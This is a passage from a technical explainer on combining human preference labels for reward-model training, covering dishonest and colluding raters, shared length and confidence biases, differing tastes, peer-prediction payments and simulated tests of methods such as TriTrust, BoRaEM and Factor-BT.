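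No method can prevent all damage from dishonest raters using only the labels. If one honest rater and one dishonest rater give opposite labels on every comparison, the labels don't show which of them is right. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this argument to larger groups. Suppose all the honest labels for a set of comparisons come from one group of at most k raters. In the worst case, k dishonest raters can cause errors on at least half of the largest such set.

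The way a company assigns comparisons therefore greatly affects how many errors dishonest raters can cause. If the same five honest raters judge 1,000 comparisons together and nobody else judges them, five dishonest raters can cause errors on 500. If each comparison goes to five different honest raters and no rater is used twice, the same argument shows only that five dishonest raters can cause errors on half a comparison. But estimating skill from agreement requires raters to share many comparisons, so a company can't spread comparisons across raters this widely.

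The paper also analyses a gentler version of the penalties, which divides each penalty equally among the raters who chose the same output. On a 6–2 split, each rater in the majority gets 1/6 and each rater in the minority gets 1/2. It can identify dishonest raters who always choose the first output, but only if honest raters are numerous and accurate enough. Most labels must be correct even when the second output is better and the dishonest raters are all wrong, so honest raters with an average accuracy of 0.8 must make up more than 62.5% of the group, and even that may not be enough.

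These penalties are higher in expectation for an independent rater who is always wrong than for a useless one who always picks the first output.

### When most raters may be dishonest

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) doesn't require most raters to be honest, but it does require the project manager to judge some items too. Raters score single items between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their errors are independent and they rank the items in roughly the same order as the project manager would, though some can be stricter than others. The rest can collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

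The manager's own judgements are essential when α is below one half. A group of dishonest raters as large as the reliable group could then copy the reliable raters' scores but shuffle which item gets which score. Both groups would be equally consistent, so no one could tell from the ratings alone which group was reliable.

The method rests on the idea that reliable raters should form one large group with similar opinions. If 30% of raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size, and the manager can check each group against a small sample of their own judgements. Two raters may have no items in common, so the method can't compare them directly. It estimates which items each rater would put in the top fraction, β, after penalising solutions in which raters have many unrelated sets of favourites. (β here is a share of the items, not a trust coefficient.)

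If there are as many items as raters, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible selection, provided that

- each rater scores at least a constant times 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) items;
- the manager scores at least a constant times ln(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²) items.

Neither number depends on the size of the dataset. This version of the theorem assumes that reliable raters' average scores match the manager's. A more general version allows different scales, but the loss in quality is larger.

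Each rater must provide eight times as many ratings if the share of reliable raters is halved, and sixteen times as many if ε is halved. If half the raters are reliable, the goal is to find the best half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per rater and about 740 for the manager, before multiplying by constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary, while the manager's number is close to the minimum.

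The manager's judgements are easier to collect than gold comparisons. They can contain random errors, and nobody has to disguise them because the manager makes them after everyone else has finished. But the method uses them to select good items, and the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate score for each rater.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use one trusted rater instead. Their method sorts raters into two groups by their patterns of agreement. In the example with five honest raters and three colluders, the patterns are clearly different:

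| | Agreement with honest raters | Agreement with colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 68% | 50% |
| Colluder | 50% | 100% |

The analyst then accepts the group that contains the trusted rater, or the larger group if it seems safe to assume that most raters are honest. With two possible answers, the method requires more than four honest raters with different error patterns. Honest raters' errors must be conditionally independent, but each rater can have different accuracies for the two answers. Dishonest raters can coordinate, but they can't see the honest raters' labels.

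With a trusted rater, these assumptions place no fixed limit on the proportion of dishonest raters. In simulations with 60 raters, this version was more accurate than the alternatives at most proportions of dishonest raters. The paper does not prove that the grouping step succeeds, and leaves a theoretical analysis to future work.

### What carries over to pairwise comparisons

The guarantees based on agreement apply to pairwise comparisons if several raters judge the same ones, though unequal gaps are still a problem. If each comparison has only one label, there are no agreement rates to analyse. Steinhardt and colleagues' method can handle raters who share no items, but it needs several scores for each item.

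Hosseini and colleagues' identifiability theorem applies to pairwise comparisons, but it covers a narrower kind of dishonesty. The theorem assumes that every rater's labels follow the signed model with the same reward function and a fixed β, so it doesn't cover a group that secretly follows another reward function.

A shared reward function can even help colluding raters. Suppose five honest raters choose the better reply 80% of the time, while three colluders always choose the reply that recommends a certain brand. Each rater judges a separate set of comparisons, the sets are the same size, all comparisons are equally difficult, and recommending the brand is unrelated to quality. Compared with guessing, a reward function that measures quality improves the log-likelihood by 0.19 for each honest label, while one that measures brand recommendations improves it by up to 0.69 for each colluding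 label. With one label per rater, the totals are 0.96 and 2.08, so the brand explains the labels better even though most raters ignore it.

### Raters who are dishonest about one subject

All these methods have trouble with a rater who is honest most of the time. Suppose a rater has an accuracy of 0.8 but reverses every label in one category, which makes up 3% of their work. Their accuracy in that category is 0.2, and their overall accuracy is

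0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.782

The reversals lower the rater's estimated accuracy by only 0.018, from 0.8 to 0.782. With 500 labels and a complete answer key, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.8 is also 0.018, so the drop is no larger than ordinary chance variation. More labels would make the estimate more precise, but the score still couldn't distinguish this rater from an honest one with an accuracy of 0.782.

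The reversed labels are even harder to detect from agreement between raters. The average product of the rater's labels with those of an honest rater of accuracy 0.8 falls from 0.36 to 0.34, a drop of about half a standard error with 500 shared comparisons. In a weighted vote, the rater loses only 8% of their influence, so the reversed labels count almost as much as honest ones.

Traganitis and Giannakis found a similar weakness in simulations where 30% of raters colluded and otherwise behaved like honest raters. When the colluders falsified only a small share of their answers, the method put everyone in one group and detected no dishonesty. A single trust coefficient also can't represent a rater who is dishonest only some of the time. Hosseini and colleagues found that their method flips the labels of a rater who consistently reverses them, but gives less weight to one who reverses only some.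 The second rater's honest labels then count for less, and the dishonest ones aren't corrected.

Scoring each category separately works much better if the analyst knows which categories to examine. The rater in the example has 15 labels in the affected category, and about three would be right instead of the expected 12. A rule that flags anyone with five or fewer correct labels out of 15 would catch this rater 94% of the time and flag an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.8 about once in 9,000 checks. For 200 raters and 33 categories of this size, that is less than one false alarm on average.

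These figures assume an answer key. Without one, the analyst has to compare each rater with the others who judged the same category, and the sign problem returns. If most of those raters reverse their labels in that category, the honest raters will look like the dishonest ones, even if a large majority of labels in every other category are honest. Gold comparisons from other categories wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the company would need some from the affected category.

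## When honest raters share mistakes or differ in taste

Honest raters can produce the same patterns of agreement as colluders without communicating. If several raters tend to prefer longer replies, they will tend to make the same mistake when the longer reply is worse. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, warns that all the raters can agree on a mistaken judgement. An analyst who infers accuracy from agreement will then trust the mistaken raters most.

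### How a shared cue swaps the scores

Suppose length points to the worse reply on 20% of comparisons. Raters 1, 2 and 3 choose the longer reply on 90% of these misleading comparisons, so they are right on only 10% of them. On the other 80% of comparisons, they are right 90% of the time. Each of them therefore has a true accuracy of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Rater 4 ignores length and is right 90% of the time on both kinds of comparison. Apart from the effect of length, the four raters' errors are unrelated.

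On ordinary comparisons, raters 1 and 2 are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82%. On misleading comparisons, they are both wrong 81% of the time and both right 1% of the time, so they again agree on 82%. Their average product is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and the same holds for any two of the first three raters. The three-rater formula then gives

squared skill of rater 1 = 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64

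The skill is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.90.

Rater 4 agrees with rater 1 on 82% of ordinary comparisons but on only 18% of misleading ones. That makes 69.2% overall, or an average product of 0.384, so

squared skill of rater 4 = 0.384 × 0.384 / 0.64 = 0.23

The skill is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.74. The scores have changed places:

| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
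|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (follow length) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 4 (ignores length) | 0.90 | 0.74 |

A second, false answer key shows why the swap is exact. It is the same as the true key, except that it lists the longer reply as better on the misleading comparisons. Raters 1, 2 and 3 each match the false key 90% of the time on every comparison, with unrelated errors. Rater 4 matches it 74% of the time. The formula correctly calculates how often each of the four raters matches the false key, rather than the true one.

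If the false key is treated as the truth, the labels fit the one-coin Dawid–Skene model perfectly, including the shares of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 votes, so they also pass every test of the model. Collecting more labels would make the scores more precise without correcting them.

The swap also makes the verdicts less accurate. In the ideal weighted vote, the estimated accuracies give raters 1, 2 and 3 a weight of 2.20 each and rater 4 a weight of 1.05, so rater 4 can never change the outcome. The verdicts are right 78% of the time, compared with the 97% the model predicts and 90% for rater 4 alone. Hiring more raters who follow length could raise accuracy to at most 80%.

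### Length, confidence and position in human judgements

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much length sways experts. They asked 51 practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time.

Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again. This time, the researchers had replaced the weaker piece with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the excellent piece when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter, the two figures break down as follows:

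- before: 50 + 7.0 (other qualities) + 13.3 (length) = 70.3
- after: 50 + 7.0 (other qualities) − 13.3 (length) = 43.7

Length then accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference above chance, though the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 94%. Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't isolate a bias toward length, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

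An effect of this size could reverse the raters' ranking. Suppose three raters choose the better output 70.3% of the time when it is longer and 43.7% of the time when it is shorter, while a fourth chooses it 70.3% of the time regardless of length. If the better output is shorter in 20% of comparisons, the true accuracies are 0.65 for the first three raters and 0.70 for the fourth. The three-rater formula estimates 0.68 for the first three and 0.67 for the fourth.

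Preference rates alone are weaker evidence of shared mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models that act as judges, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. But the longer responses may really have been more relevant.

The evidence on confidence is older and comes from people who checked answers for errors rather than choosing between two. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively language models wrote and found that crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers. If the same happens in comparisons, raters will tend to share a preference for confident but wrong replies.

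Position is the easiest of the three cues to control, because developers can randomise the order of the responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used data with randomised order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Some raters may still have favoured the first response and others the second, with the two habits cancelling out overall.

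Adding language models as extra raters may not expose a bias that human raters share, because the models can have the same bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than people's. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that language models comparing two responses favoured assertive, wordy and sycophantic ones, even when told to assess only whether the response followed the user's instructions.

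Models may also share mistakes with one another. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* typically agreed with each other about 80% of the time and with people about 70% of the time. The three-rater formula would convert those rates to an accuracy of 0.89 for the models and 0.76 for the people. The same rates could arise because the models are more consistent judges than individual people, or because the models share errors that people don't make.

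### When raters want different things

Differences in taste lead to the same arithmetic without anyone making a mistake. Suppose most raters belong to one group and a few to another, and the groups' preferences differ on 30% of comparisons. Every rater reports their own group's preference 90% of the time. Measured against the majority's preferences, a minority rater's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

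Estimating accuracy from agreement rates gives the same figure. A minority rater agrees with a majority rater on 62.8% of comparisons, so their average product is 0.256. When the minority rater is grouped with two majority raters, the formula gives a squared skill of 0.256 × 0.256 / 0.64 = 0.10, which corresponds to a skill of 0.32 and an accuracy of 0.66.

The figure of 0.66 correctly measures how often this person matches the majority, but it understates how faithfully the person reports a preference, which is 0.90. The difference comes from the assumption that each comparison has a single true preference, not from anything the rater did. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* says this assumption does not always hold in fields such as medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and the evaluation of art.

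A company that drops every rater below 0.7 would remove the whole minority. The remaining raters would agree with each other more, so the dataset would appear to have improved, although it would reflect only one group's taste.

A majority rater who guesses on 60% of comparisons would also score 0.66. The company can tell this rater from the minority rater by asking each of them the same questions twice. If a rater's errors are unrelated from one occasion to the next, the minority rater gives matching answers 82% of the time and the guesser 55%.

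Repeating questions cannot show why the minority rater differs. Someone who always reads "helpful" differently from the other raters will still give the same answer each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks alone cannot detect this. They suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. The remedy depends on the cause. The company may want to train a model for each group if their values differ, but it should rewrite the question if they have understood it differently.

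### What agreement can reveal about shared errors

If a single true preference explains all the agreement, the matrix of average products has rank one once the diagonal is corrected. The first example passes this check despite the shared error, because m₁₂ × m₃₄, m₁₃ × m₂₄ and m₁₄ × m₂₃ all equal 0.25.

Adding a fifth rater who also ignores length and is right 90% of the time makes the problem visible. Raters 4 and 5 agree on 82% of comparisons, so their average product is 0.64. Then

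m₁₂ × m₄₅ = 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, but m₁₄ × m₂₅ = 0.384 × 0.384 = 0.15

The products should be equal but aren't, so the analyst knows that some raters share errors. As with colluding raters, the check doesn't show which group to believe, and an analyst who sides with the larger group would be wrong here.

Differences in taste between groups also show up in the second eigenvector. In the earlier example of 60 majority and 40 minority raters, the leading eigenvector accounts for 72% of the corrected matrix and the second for the remaining 28%. The Spectral Meta-Learner gives each minority rater three-quarters of a majority rater's weight. The minority still loses almost every comparison on which the groups differ, because its 40 raters together carry the weight of only 30 majority raters, against the majority's 60.

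If the check fails, the analyst can sort raters into groups by how often they agree. In the taste example, two raters agree on 82% of comparisons if they belong to the same group and on 63% if they don't. With 100 shared comparisons, that difference is about three standard errors. If the analyst then scores each rater only against their own group, everyone gets the correct 0.90. This assumes that raters within a group differ only through unrelated errors. If the same cue has misled a whole group, its members also get 0.90.

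Choosing between the groups requires a judgement from outside the data. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues uses the project manager's own ratings to choose, so when groups differ in taste, it selects the group whose taste matches the manager's.

When every rater follows the same cue, such as length, to the same extent, the labels alone cannot distinguish the cue from quality. An agreement formula, an EM algorithm and a trained reward model would all treat the preference for length as part of the true preference. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as labels from a trusted rater who is known to ignore the cue, or an experiment that varies output length.

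Gold comparisons also work if the company chooses them to test for the cue. On comparisons where the longer reply is worse, a rater from the first example who follows length is right 10% of the time, and rater 4 is right 90% of the time. Five such comparisons are enough to classify either kind of rater correctly 99% of the time. A company that lets a reward model pick its gold comparisons could miss the problem, because if the model has learned to favour length from the same raters, it may give wrong answers with high confidence.

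### Modelling the sources of shared errors

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) puts a layer of hidden sources between the true answers and the raters. Each source matches the truth with some probability, and each rater copies one source with some errors. Once the true answer is fixed, two raters' errors are related only when they copy the same source and so share its mistakes.

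Suppose nine raters form three groups of three. Each group has a different cue, and each cue is misleading on its own random 20% of comparisons. If each rater follows their group's cue 90% of the time, their true accuracy is 0.74, as before. The average product of two raters' answers is 0.64 if they are in the same group and 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23 if they are in different groups.

An analyst who picks three raters from one group gets an estimated accuracy of 0.90, while picking one rater from each group gives 0.23 × 0.23 / 0.23 = 0.23, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 0.74. So the main task is to find the groups.

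Jaffe and colleagues do this by giving every pair of raters a dependence score. For raters i and j, the method goes through the possible choices of two other raters, k and l, and adds up

|mᵢⱼ × mₖₗ − mᵢₗ × mₖⱼ|

The paper uses covariances, which equal the average products when each rater chooses each side equally often. If all four raters come from different groups, the difference is zero. If i and j share a source and k and l each have their own, the difference in the example is 0.64 × 0.23 − 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.09. With many groups, pairs that share a source therefore get much higher scores, and a clustering algorithm can group the raters by source. The method then estimates how well each rater copies their source, and estimates the sources' accuracy by treating them as raters.

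The guarantee for the scores requires a lot of diversity. With the accuracies in the example and groups of equal size, the paper's bounds ensure a clear gap between the two kinds of pair only if there are at least 23 groups. The method did better than this guarantee in simulations with 20 classifiers, some of which shared a single source. Its verdicts were close to the best possible when no more than six classifiers shared the source, but got worse as that number grew.

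Jaffe and colleagues also tested the method on three datasets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, in which more than 100 programs each judged over 100,000 items. Its error rates were 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumes independent errors. Human raters judge far fewer items and have only some of them in common, so the average products, and the scores built from them, would be much less precise.

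The method also needs several independent sources. Jaffe and colleagues note that if all raters depend on one source, the model fits equally well when that source is taken to be the truth. With two sources, as with two raters, agreement determines only the product of their skills. Three or more sources are enough only if they share no mistakes, and a preference for length found in every group would break that assumption.

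Later work changes the form of the model. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (2024) applies the idea of hidden groups to continuous scores. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) uses a neural network with layers of hidden units. With a single hidden unit, this network is equivalent to the Dawid–Skene model. More flexible models can describe more kinds of dependence, but they do not let us determine which hidden unit represents the truth if all the raters share an error.

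### Adding known cues to the model

If the analyst can name the cue, the model can include it directly. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, introduced Factor-BT for this purpose. The chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is

w × σ(gap) + (1 − w) × σ(cue effect)

Here w is the share of comparisons that the rater judges on quality. For a single cue, the cue effect is the rater's sensitivity to the cue if only A has it, the negative of that sensitivity if only B has it, and zero otherwise. With several cues, the effects add up. Each rater has their own w and sensitivities.

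A rater might have a w of 0.8 and pick the longer output 90% of the time when not judging quality. At a gap of 1, this rater chooses the better output 76% of the time if it is longer and 60% if it is shorter. Crowd-BT has only one number for the rater, so it would average the two rates. Factor-BT can attribute the difference to length and correct the rewards for it.

The correction assumes that the cue has nothing to do with the true preference. That is safe for position, since a developer can show the same two outputs in either order and see what changes. An output's length stays the same in every comparison. Consider a simpler model that adds the cue to the gap:

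log-odds of choosing A = gap + sensitivity × (length of A − length of B)

If a model adds the reward and each rater's sensitivity to length, then raising the reward by one point per 100 words and lowering every rater's sensitivity by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. The labels therefore determine how much more length sways one rater than another, but not how much it sways the group as a whole. Factor-BT doesn't simply add the two effects, so it may be able to separate them, but only if its formula describes the raters accurately.

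Bugakova and colleagues tested the model on a bias that many raters were likely to share. Workers on a platform owned by Yandex, a Russian search company, compared the first page of Google results for a query with the fifth page of Yandex results. Google's page should have won, but workers tended to favour Yandex, whose design some could recognise. They then added artificial workers who always chose the page on the left. Only Factor-BT and the plain Bradley–Terry model kept Google ahead no matter how many artificial workers the researchers added.

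In a second test, Yandex's page was better, and half of the artificial workers always chose the left page while the other half always chose Yandex. Factor-BT and Crowd-BT both ranked the pages correctly, but Crowd-BT was steadier, even though it doesn't model cues. Bugakova and colleagues leave the explanation for further study. A likely reason is that the workers who always chose Yandex were always right, so trusting them did no harm.

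### Paying raters for agreement

A company that uses agreement-based scores to set pay or decide whom to keep in effect rewards agreement. In the first example, rater 4 agrees with each of the others on 69% of comparisons and could raise this to 82% by following length as they do. A rater with minority taste could likewise go from 63% to 82% by reporting the majority's taste. Raters can learn to do this without understanding the formula, by noticing which choices earn them more. As they adapt, agreement and estimated accuracy both rise while the labels become less informative.

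Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that aim to make honest judgement the best-paid strategy without an answer key. One design pays two raters as follows:

payment = agreement on the same comparisons − agreement between answers to different comparisons

The table shows the average payment per comparison if both raters see the outputs in the same random order:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same comparisons | Agreement across different comparisons | Payment |
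|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly (accuracy 0.9, unrelated errors) | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first output | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The payment equals half the covariance of the two raters' labels. Suppose each rater gets only an impression of which output is better from a comparison, and turns it into a label by a fixed rule that may include some guessing. Each rater's rule then multiplies the covariance of the two raters' impressions by a number between −1 and 1. If that covariance is positive, no pair of rules pays more than honest reporting by both raters, and a rater with an honest partner does best by being honest too. Two raters who both reverse every label earn just as much, so the payment rule doesn't determine the overall sign either. The payment must also be large enough to make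 careful reading worth the effort.

The guarantee no longer holds if raters can also see another signal that their colleagues respond to, such as length. In the table, judging by length earns more than judging honestly. A minority rater who can predict the majority's taste also has an incentive to misreport, since honest reporting earns 0.13 with a majority partner and imitation earns up to 0.32. Peer prediction therefore still rewards guessing the consensus, although it removes the reward for agreeing without looking at the outputs.

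Gold comparisons can restore the incentive to be honest if they are ones where the shared cue gives the wrong answer. Suppose a rater's colleagues all choose the longer output, which is better on 80% of ordinary comparisons. A rater who judges honestly with an accuracy of 0.9 then earns 0.24 units per comparison, while one who chooses the longer output earns 0.50. The company could hide gold comparisons in which the longer output is worse and pay 10 units for each correct answer. An honest rater would earn 9 units on average for each, and a rater who follows length would earn nothing. Honesty would then pay better if more than about 3% of the comparisons were gold.

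## Tests where the true order is known

Researchers can test an estimator on comparisons whose right answers they know but withhold from it. Some generate the labels with a program, which lets them set the true rewards and each rater's reliability. Others ask real people questions with a measurable answer, such as which of two strangers is older. In a simulation, researchers know each rater's true reliability as well as the true ranking, but the simulated raters follow the programmer's assumptions about how people behave.

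### Finding the right orientation

TriTrust, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, learns a reward function together with a trust coefficient (β) for each rater. Their simplest test used 500 artificial items, with no robot or language model involved. Each item was a sequence of 50 random states, and a hidden rule determined how much each state added to the item's reward. They divided the items among the raters, so that no two raters judged the same pair, and each rater labelled 256 pairs. The true β was 1 for reliable raters, 0 for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. Given the spread of rewards, a reliable rater chooses the better item about 72% of the time.

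TriTrust had to recover the hidden rule from the labels and the raters' identities. A run counted as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200 for each mixture of raters:

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
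| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero, TriTrust ranked the items the right way round in every run with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, but in no run with one reliable rater and three reversed raters. Its ranking agreed with the majority in both cases, as the honest-majority condition implies.

The learned trust coefficients had the right signs too. With one reversed rater, they averaged 0.84 for the reliable raters and −0.84 for the reversed one. With one random rater instead, they averaged 0.88 for the reliable raters and about zero for the random one. Sampling error probably explains most of the shortfall from 1. Even with the exact rewards, a β estimated from 256 such labels would have a standard error of about 0.14. TriTrust scales the largest coefficient to 1, so equally reliable raters whose estimates are lower by chance end up below 1.

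Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with ten raters in all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed, with 100 runs of each. Starting from zero, TriTrust found the right orientation in about 99% of runs for the 30 mixtures with more reliable than reversed raters, about half for the six with equal numbers of each, and almost none for the 30 with more reversed than reliable raters. Random raters made little difference, although a large number of them made the results less clear-cut when the numbers of reliable and reversed raters were close. A "reliable majority" therefore means more reliable raters than reversed ones, even if most of the group is guessing.

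The starting rewards mattered about as much as the mix of raters. In a further set of runs, Hosseini and colleagues varied the typical gap between two items before training began:

| Typical gap at the start | 3 reliable, 1 random | 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 1 reliable, 3 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 98.5% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 13% | 34.5% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 16% | 81.5% |

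According to the paper, a neural network with ordinary starting values would begin with a gap of about 0.25 to 0.5, so a developer who took no special care in choosing those values would probably have been safe in this test.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures to raters who gain trust early because they happen to agree with the random initial rewards. This explains how a run can get stuck in the wrong orientation, but only about half of runs should start that way. So it doesn't explain why runs with three reliable raters and one random rater succeeded only 13% to 18% of the time at a gap of 1.4, and never at a gap of 6.

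The team also tested weaker and less consistent reversed raters alongside three reliable ones. When the reversed rater's β was −0.5 or −0.25, the learned coefficient shrank in proportion. A rater who reversed a random half of their labels got a coefficient near zero, which is correct because such labels carry no information about the true order. A rater who reversed a quarter got one slightly above zero. Starting from zero, TriTrust found the right orientation in all of these runs.

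These were favourable conditions. TriTrust fitted the rewards with the same formula that had generated them, and the raters followed the signed model exactly.

### Training simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues then used TriTrust to train simulated robots. They built it into PEBBLE, an existing method that learns a reward function from comparisons between short clips of a robot's behaviour, trains the robot on that function, and then collects comparisons of the new behaviour. Four simulated raters judged separate sets of clips. They compared this version with ordinary PEBBLE, which gives all raters equal weight, and with RIME and MCP, two methods designed to handle individual wrong labels. As an upper reference, they also trained a robot directly on the true reward.

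With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, TriTrust reached a success rate of about 85% on Sweep-Into, a robot arm task, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME levelled off at roughly half of TriTrust's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah-Run, where a robot must run fast, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best competing method about 570. When a random rater replaced the reversed one, every method had some success on Sweep-Into, and TriTrust's lead was smaller on both tasks.

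One reversed rater in four could ruin training when data is limited. The reversed rater cancels out one of the reliable raters, which halves the average signal in a label, so a reward model that trusts everyone equally needs about four times as many labels to make up for this. With unlimited data, that model should still rank outputs correctly as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Robot training can also amplify early mistakes, because the learned reward determines what the robot tries next and therefore which clips the raters see.

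RIME and MCP don't use the raters' identities, so their poor results show the value of knowing who gave each label more than the value of TriTrust's particular formula. A test on another task, Walker-Walk, gives a fairer comparison. The five raters were two reliable, two random and one reversed, and one rival used Crowd-BT's formula, with its probability q for each rater, on the same reward network:

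| Method | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| TriTrust | about 950 |
| Crowd-BT's formula | about 850, later falling to about 700 |
| TriTrust without extra weighting | about 550 |

The extra weighting multiplies each label's effect on the reward function by the size of the rater's trust coefficient, relative to the average. Without it, the random raters kept disturbing the rewards, and the signed model did worse than Crowd-BT's formula. In this test, using this weighting in training made more difference than the choice between the two models.

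Results on Walker-Walk also suggested that a reversed rater is more useful than a random one. With two reliable and three random raters, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random rater with a reversed one raised the score to 533. Across four such replacements, the average gain was 98 at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and was gone by 3,000. One of the four replacements lowered the early score, and each result came from only five runs.

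### Simulated crowds with hundreds of raters

TriTrust's raters each gave 256 labels in the test without a robot, far more than many crowdworkers provide. Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on larger crowds with fewer labels per rater. They drew each rater's β at random between −1 and 1, so about half the raters were reversed.

In one test, 500 raters compared 100 items, giving between 2,000 and 100,000 labels in total, or 4 to 200 per rater. Plain Bradley–Terry, which weights all raters equally, ranked the items poorly however many labels it had, because the reliable and reversed raters cancelled each other out. BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the signed model of Jin and colleagues all did well. BoRaEM did better than Crowd-BT when there were fewer than 4,000 labels, or eight per rater.

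In another test, Shejole and colleagues kept the number of labels at 25,000 and increased the number of raters from 500 to 8,000. Every method got worse as the labels per rater fell from 50 to about 3, and Crowd-BT got worse faster than BoRaEM. In a separate test, they increased the number of items from 50 to 2,500, and the methods that estimate reliability got worse once there were more than 1,000 items. The paper lists 20,000 raters and 1,000 comparisons for this test, but the two numbers are probably swapped, because they would leave most raters without any labels.

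These results are hard to reconcile with the sign problem. If 500 raters have coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1, either the reliable raters or the reversed ones will slightly outweigh the other group by chance. A method that follows the majority should therefore rank the items backwards in about half of such crowds.

In a separate test on real data, Shejole and colleagues varied the starting value of β and found that BoRaEM performed identically whether every rater started at a given value or at its negative. In the signed model, those two starts should lead to opposite rankings. The equal performance suggests that some step in the evaluation corrects the sign, although the paper doesn't describe one. If the simulations used the same correction, they tested whether BoRaEM can separate the two kinds of rater, but not whether it can identify which kind is reliable.

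Shejole and colleagues repeated the tests without reversed raters, keeping every rater's β between 0 and 1. When labels were scarce, plain Bradley–Terry ranked the items better than BoRaEM, Crowd-BT or the model of Jin and colleagues. The reliability methods did better only when labels were plentiful. With 500 raters and 2,000 labels, a method that estimates reliability has to fit 500 extra numbers from an average of four labels each, and errors in those numbers hurt the ranking more than the added information helps.

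### Simulated crowds closer to real ones

Chhan and colleagues tried to give their simulated raters realistic error rates. Each rater had a random sensitivity to the gap, a random tendency to weight the end of a clip more heavily, and up to a 20% chance of an accidental error. Most error rates fell between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had measured in people. Every rater judged every pair, and the researchers combined the labels with the Spectral Meta-Learner, the vote whose weights come from the leading eigenvector.

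In simulations of 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 raters), the Spectral Meta-Learner made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The difference was usually less than 4 percentage points, but larger when the raters' error rates differed more. In nearly all the crowds, the combined labels were also more accurate than those of the best single rater.

Chhan and colleagues then trained simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because the Spectral Meta-Learner beat the majority vote by about 4 points, and the other because the two methods were about equally accurate. With the first crowd, robots trained on the Spectral Meta-Learner's labels did better on all three tasks. With the second, the difference was small. The reported averages leave out the two best and two worst of every ten runs, which keeps a lucky run from distorting the average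 but would also hide an occasional run where training failed.

Another experiment tested whether the weights could distinguish raters with different preferences. Of 15 raters, 11 wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. After 100,000 steps, they no longer did. By then, the attempts in which the robot moved forward fastest were also the ones in which it jumped highest, so both groups preferred the same clips.

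With 150 raters split into groups of 110 and 40, a clustering algorithm found the two groups from the weights alone, again only at the earlier stage. Chhan and colleagues then combined the labels within each group. The combined labels matched the majority's true preferences every time and the minority's about 99% of the time.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) lets reliability vary from one label to the next. Its method, Deep Crowd-BT, keeps Crowd-BT's formula but uses a small neural network to calculate a separate q for each label. The network's inputs are who gave the label, how other raters labeled the same pair, and which clip the current reward model scores higher. A label that contradicts several trusted raters can therefore get a low q even if the rater who gave it is usually reliable.

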